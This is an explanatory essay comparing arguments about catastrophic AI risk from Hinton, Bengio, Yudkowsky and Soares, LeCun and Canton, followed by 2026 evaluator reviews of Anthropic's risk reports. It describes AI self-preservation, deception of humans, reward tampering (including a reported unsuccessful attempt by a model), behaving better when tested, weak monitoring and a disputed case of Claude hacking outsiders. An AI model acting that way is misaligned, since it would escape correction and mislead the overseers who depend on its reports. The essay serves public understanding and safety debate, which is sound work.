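Thompson asked Hinton whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20 per cent in the next 20 years. Hinton replied "More or less, yes", and added that such numbers were "all just gut feelings". They then clarified that they meant a 20 per cent chance of AI killing everyone. Hinton also said he had been wrong by roughly a factor of three in 2016, when he expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years. He was wrong more about speed than direction, so a similar mistake about catastrophe would delay the danger without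 removing it.

He wants international research institutes to study how to train AI to be benevolent. The most powerful systems would then control any malevolent ones that bad actors built, because people could not. He hoped that the United States and China might at least cooperate on making AI less likely to want to take over. The plan depends on somebody learning to instil benevolence reliably, a skill Yudkowsky thinks developers lack.

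### Bengio: goals that nobody chose

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, direct their warning at agents, meaning systems that observe their surroundings and act on them to achieve goals. A system could be highly intelligent without being much of an agent. Their argument is:

1. Leading companies are building agents that can plan and act on their own across almost all human tasks.
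2. Nobody knows how to give an agent exactly the goals that people intend.
3. Almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gain control of its surroundings.
4. An agent weaker than people would have reason to deceive them, and a much stronger one would have little reason to keep a bargain with them.

The conclusion is that capable agents could permanently escape human control. Because the harm would be extreme and nobody knows its probability, developers should not build superintelligent agents until they can make them safe.

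This argument depends on the premise that people can't set an agent's goals exactly. An agent that fully shared its makers' aims would let them switch it off whenever they wanted, even if staying on would help with its other work. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways of getting the goals wrong. In goal misspecification, the agent follows the letter of an instruction that has a loophole, as people do with tax law. In goal misgeneralisation, the instruction is sound, but the agent learns a different goal that happens to look right in testing. For example, a delivery robot that practises only in buildings where the exit is beside the lift might learn to head for lifts instead of exits, and nobody would know until it worked in a building with a different floor plan.

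A third route is reward tampering, in which an agent that learns by earning a score might take control of the scoring and give itself the maximum. It would then have reason to stop anyone from interfering. Bengio and colleagues note that a leading developer has already seen one model make unsuccessful attempts at reward tampering.

On a World Economic Forum podcast recorded in Davos about three years after ChatGPT's release, Bengio suggested that models also acquire self-preservation because they first learn by imitating human writing, and people do not want to die. He saw no need to assume that the systems are conscious.

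Bengio's alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. In the short term it could act as a guardrail on ordinary agents. Suppose an agent proposed installing an update on a hospital's computers. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the update if it exceeded a limit set by people.

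Predictions can change the world, for example when an election forecast persuades people to stay home. Bengio and colleagues would deal with this by asking the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, which would bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities.

Someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its advice and reporting the results, a weakness its designers acknowledge. A guardrail would also have to predict the effects of an action that a very capable agent may have chosen because they are hard to predict. Bengio said on the podcast that he thought a technical solution existed, but he did not know whether there was time to build and deploy it. He was less optimistic about the politics, because people could still use a safe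 system to seize power.

Bengio gives no probability of his own and calls himself agnostic. He cited a poll in which 40 per cent of machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at 10 per cent, and said nobody should accept such a gamble. He counted the end of democracy as a catastrophe, as well as the end of humanity, so the figure can't be compared directly with Hinton's.

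### Yudkowsky and Soares: training misses its target

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made their case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It comes down to these steps:

1. Developers grow modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and they do not understand what the numbers mean.
2. Rewarding a behaviour does not reliably produce a system that wants what the developers wanted.
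3. A system that becomes very good at difficult tasks will pursue ends of its own with great persistence.
4. Almost any such ends would give a superintelligence a use for the matter and energy that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.

Conclusion: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

The argument depends most on its second step, which Yudkowsky and Soares support with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and people ended up with a taste for sweetness. They then invented sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories. Nobody who knew only what natural selection rewarded would have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI's preferences to differ from what it was trained for in equally strange ways once it can create new options for itself.

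The analogy is suggestive, but training differs from natural selection in ways that could help. Developers can test a model, notice an unwanted habit and train it again, while natural selection has no foresight. Much more would also have to go wrong for a system with slightly wrong goals to kill everybody. A superintelligence that cared somewhat about people might leave them alive even if it cared more about other things.

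Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. A model that people can still switch off has reason to behave well whatever its goals, and the first real test comes when it could get away with disobeying. This makes their theory hard to refute, since good behaviour today would count for little against it.

They want to stop AI development. They would put even small clusters of advanced chips under international monitoring, with a suggested limit of eight of the best processors available in 2024, and would outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. This ban is meant to keep better algorithms from undermining the chip limit, but it would also criminalize a great deal of ordinary computer science.

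### Three estimates that do not measure the same thing

Hinton's 20 per cent covers 20 years and allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares consider what happens if somebody does build one. They treat the outcome as easy to predict and the date as hard, much as we can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. Someone who shared their near-certainty about the outcome but saw only a one in four chance of superintelligence by 2045 would put the risk over that period at just under 25 per cent, close to Hinton's figure.

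Other gaps are real, and small disagreements can produce them. Suppose that extinction requires three steps: developers build a superintelligence, its goals conflict with human survival, and people fail to stop it. The numbers here are illustrative and are not estimates by any of the three researchers. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Someone who gives each step 30 per cent gets 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. A difference of less than threefold at each step becomes a 19-fold difference in the final estimate.

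If the first person were persuaded that better design lowered the chance of conflicting goals to 30 per cent, and kept the other two steps at 80 per cent, their total would fall sharply, to about 19 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last must therefore be the chance of failing to stop a misaligned superintelligent system, even if a person is confident of stopping most misaligned systems. Splitting almost any event into enough steps can also make it look improbable, an error Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy.

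Their remedies also conflict. Hinton would rely on benevolent superintelligences to keep order, whereas Bengio thinks it reckless to build superintelligent agents before anyone knows how to control them. Yudkowsky would object to both proposals because a safety method has to work the first time somebody relies on it against a superintelligence.

### LeCun: safety as a matter of design

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the danger is much smaller. Thompson, who had spoken to LeCun the day before interviewing Hinton, relayed his reasons. LeCun thought language models couldn't become powerful enough to do very serious harm, because they had no model of the world, learned mostly from text and couldn't plan. He also thought they were unlikely to turn against people, because somebody would have to design bad intentions into them.

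Hinton answered that AI was improving on all those fronts. The claim about planning has since become harder to defend. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks, according to a critic whose list of complaints Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

LeCun's point about design would hold even if AI became powerful. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed an agent that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one that best meets its objectives. Its designers would build in the basic objectives, and training could not alter them. If that worked, engineers could install limits directly instead of hoping that training had instilled them. This challenges the premise that both Bengio and Yudkowsky rely on.

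Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such limits down, because they think it impossible to define right and wrong formally without listing every case. A built-in cost for harming people would also work only as well as the system had learned to recognise harm. On the podcast Bengio said that companies already tell their models to behave well and that it doesn't work, especially when two instructions conflict. That is a fair criticism of instructions, but it doesn't prove that LeCun's costs would fail, since they would be part of the machine.

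LeCun could accept that the first version would have faults and still expect engineers to correct them, as they did with aircraft. That would work only if the faults appeared while the systems were still weak enough for people to fix them, and Yudkowsky thinks the decisive faults will not appear that early.

### Canton: bad intentions belong to people

Cristian Canton heads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre in Barcelona. According to ARA's *Cristian Canton*, he spent more than 15 years at large companies such as Meta and Microsoft before joining the centre. In an interview by Carlos del Castillo (2026), *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, he says AI "is not going to kill us all" and that the real risk is misuse by "actors with bad intentions".

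His position has the advantage of relying on fewer uncertain steps, as the probability example illustrates. Nobody has to show that an AI system would develop hostile goals, because many people already have them. Hinton and Bengio also take misuse seriously. Hinton wants companies that make chemicals to order to check that a customer's sequence is not dangerous, and Bengio fears that organisations will use chatbots to shift public opinion one conversation at a time.

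But evidence of misuse does not count against the risk of losing control of AI, and the two can overlap. Bengio and colleagues consider people who might deliberately release a self-preserving AI, some because they want machines to replace humanity. The bad actors Canton describes could therefore cause the disaster he rules out.

Misuse and misalignment call for different safeguards. A company worried about misuse would vet its customers and refuse dangerous requests, but those measures would do little about a misaligned model that its own engineers were using. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats use inside the company as the more likely source of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

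### What evaluators found in 2026

All three researchers worry mainly about systems more capable than today's, so tests of current models can't settle the argument, but they can show whether developers would notice if a model had a dangerous goal.

In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It worried most that a model might recognise a test and behave better than usual. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

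Anthropic's August report covered its models from February to July 2026 and was less reassuring. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its notice. But it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, so its case depended heavily on the misalignment being absent.

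Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

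The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not an independent test of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

These findings give some support to both sides. LeCun and Canton can point out that evaluators looked for serious present danger and judged it low. Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky can reply that it was low mainly because the systems were weak, and that developers are working to make them more capable.

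Even known incidents are open to dispute. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that cases in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked back the letter, and Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's complaint about it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or taught them to pass the tests.

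If a risk is rated low because models have limited capabilities, the rating has to be revised as the models improve. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to such research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.
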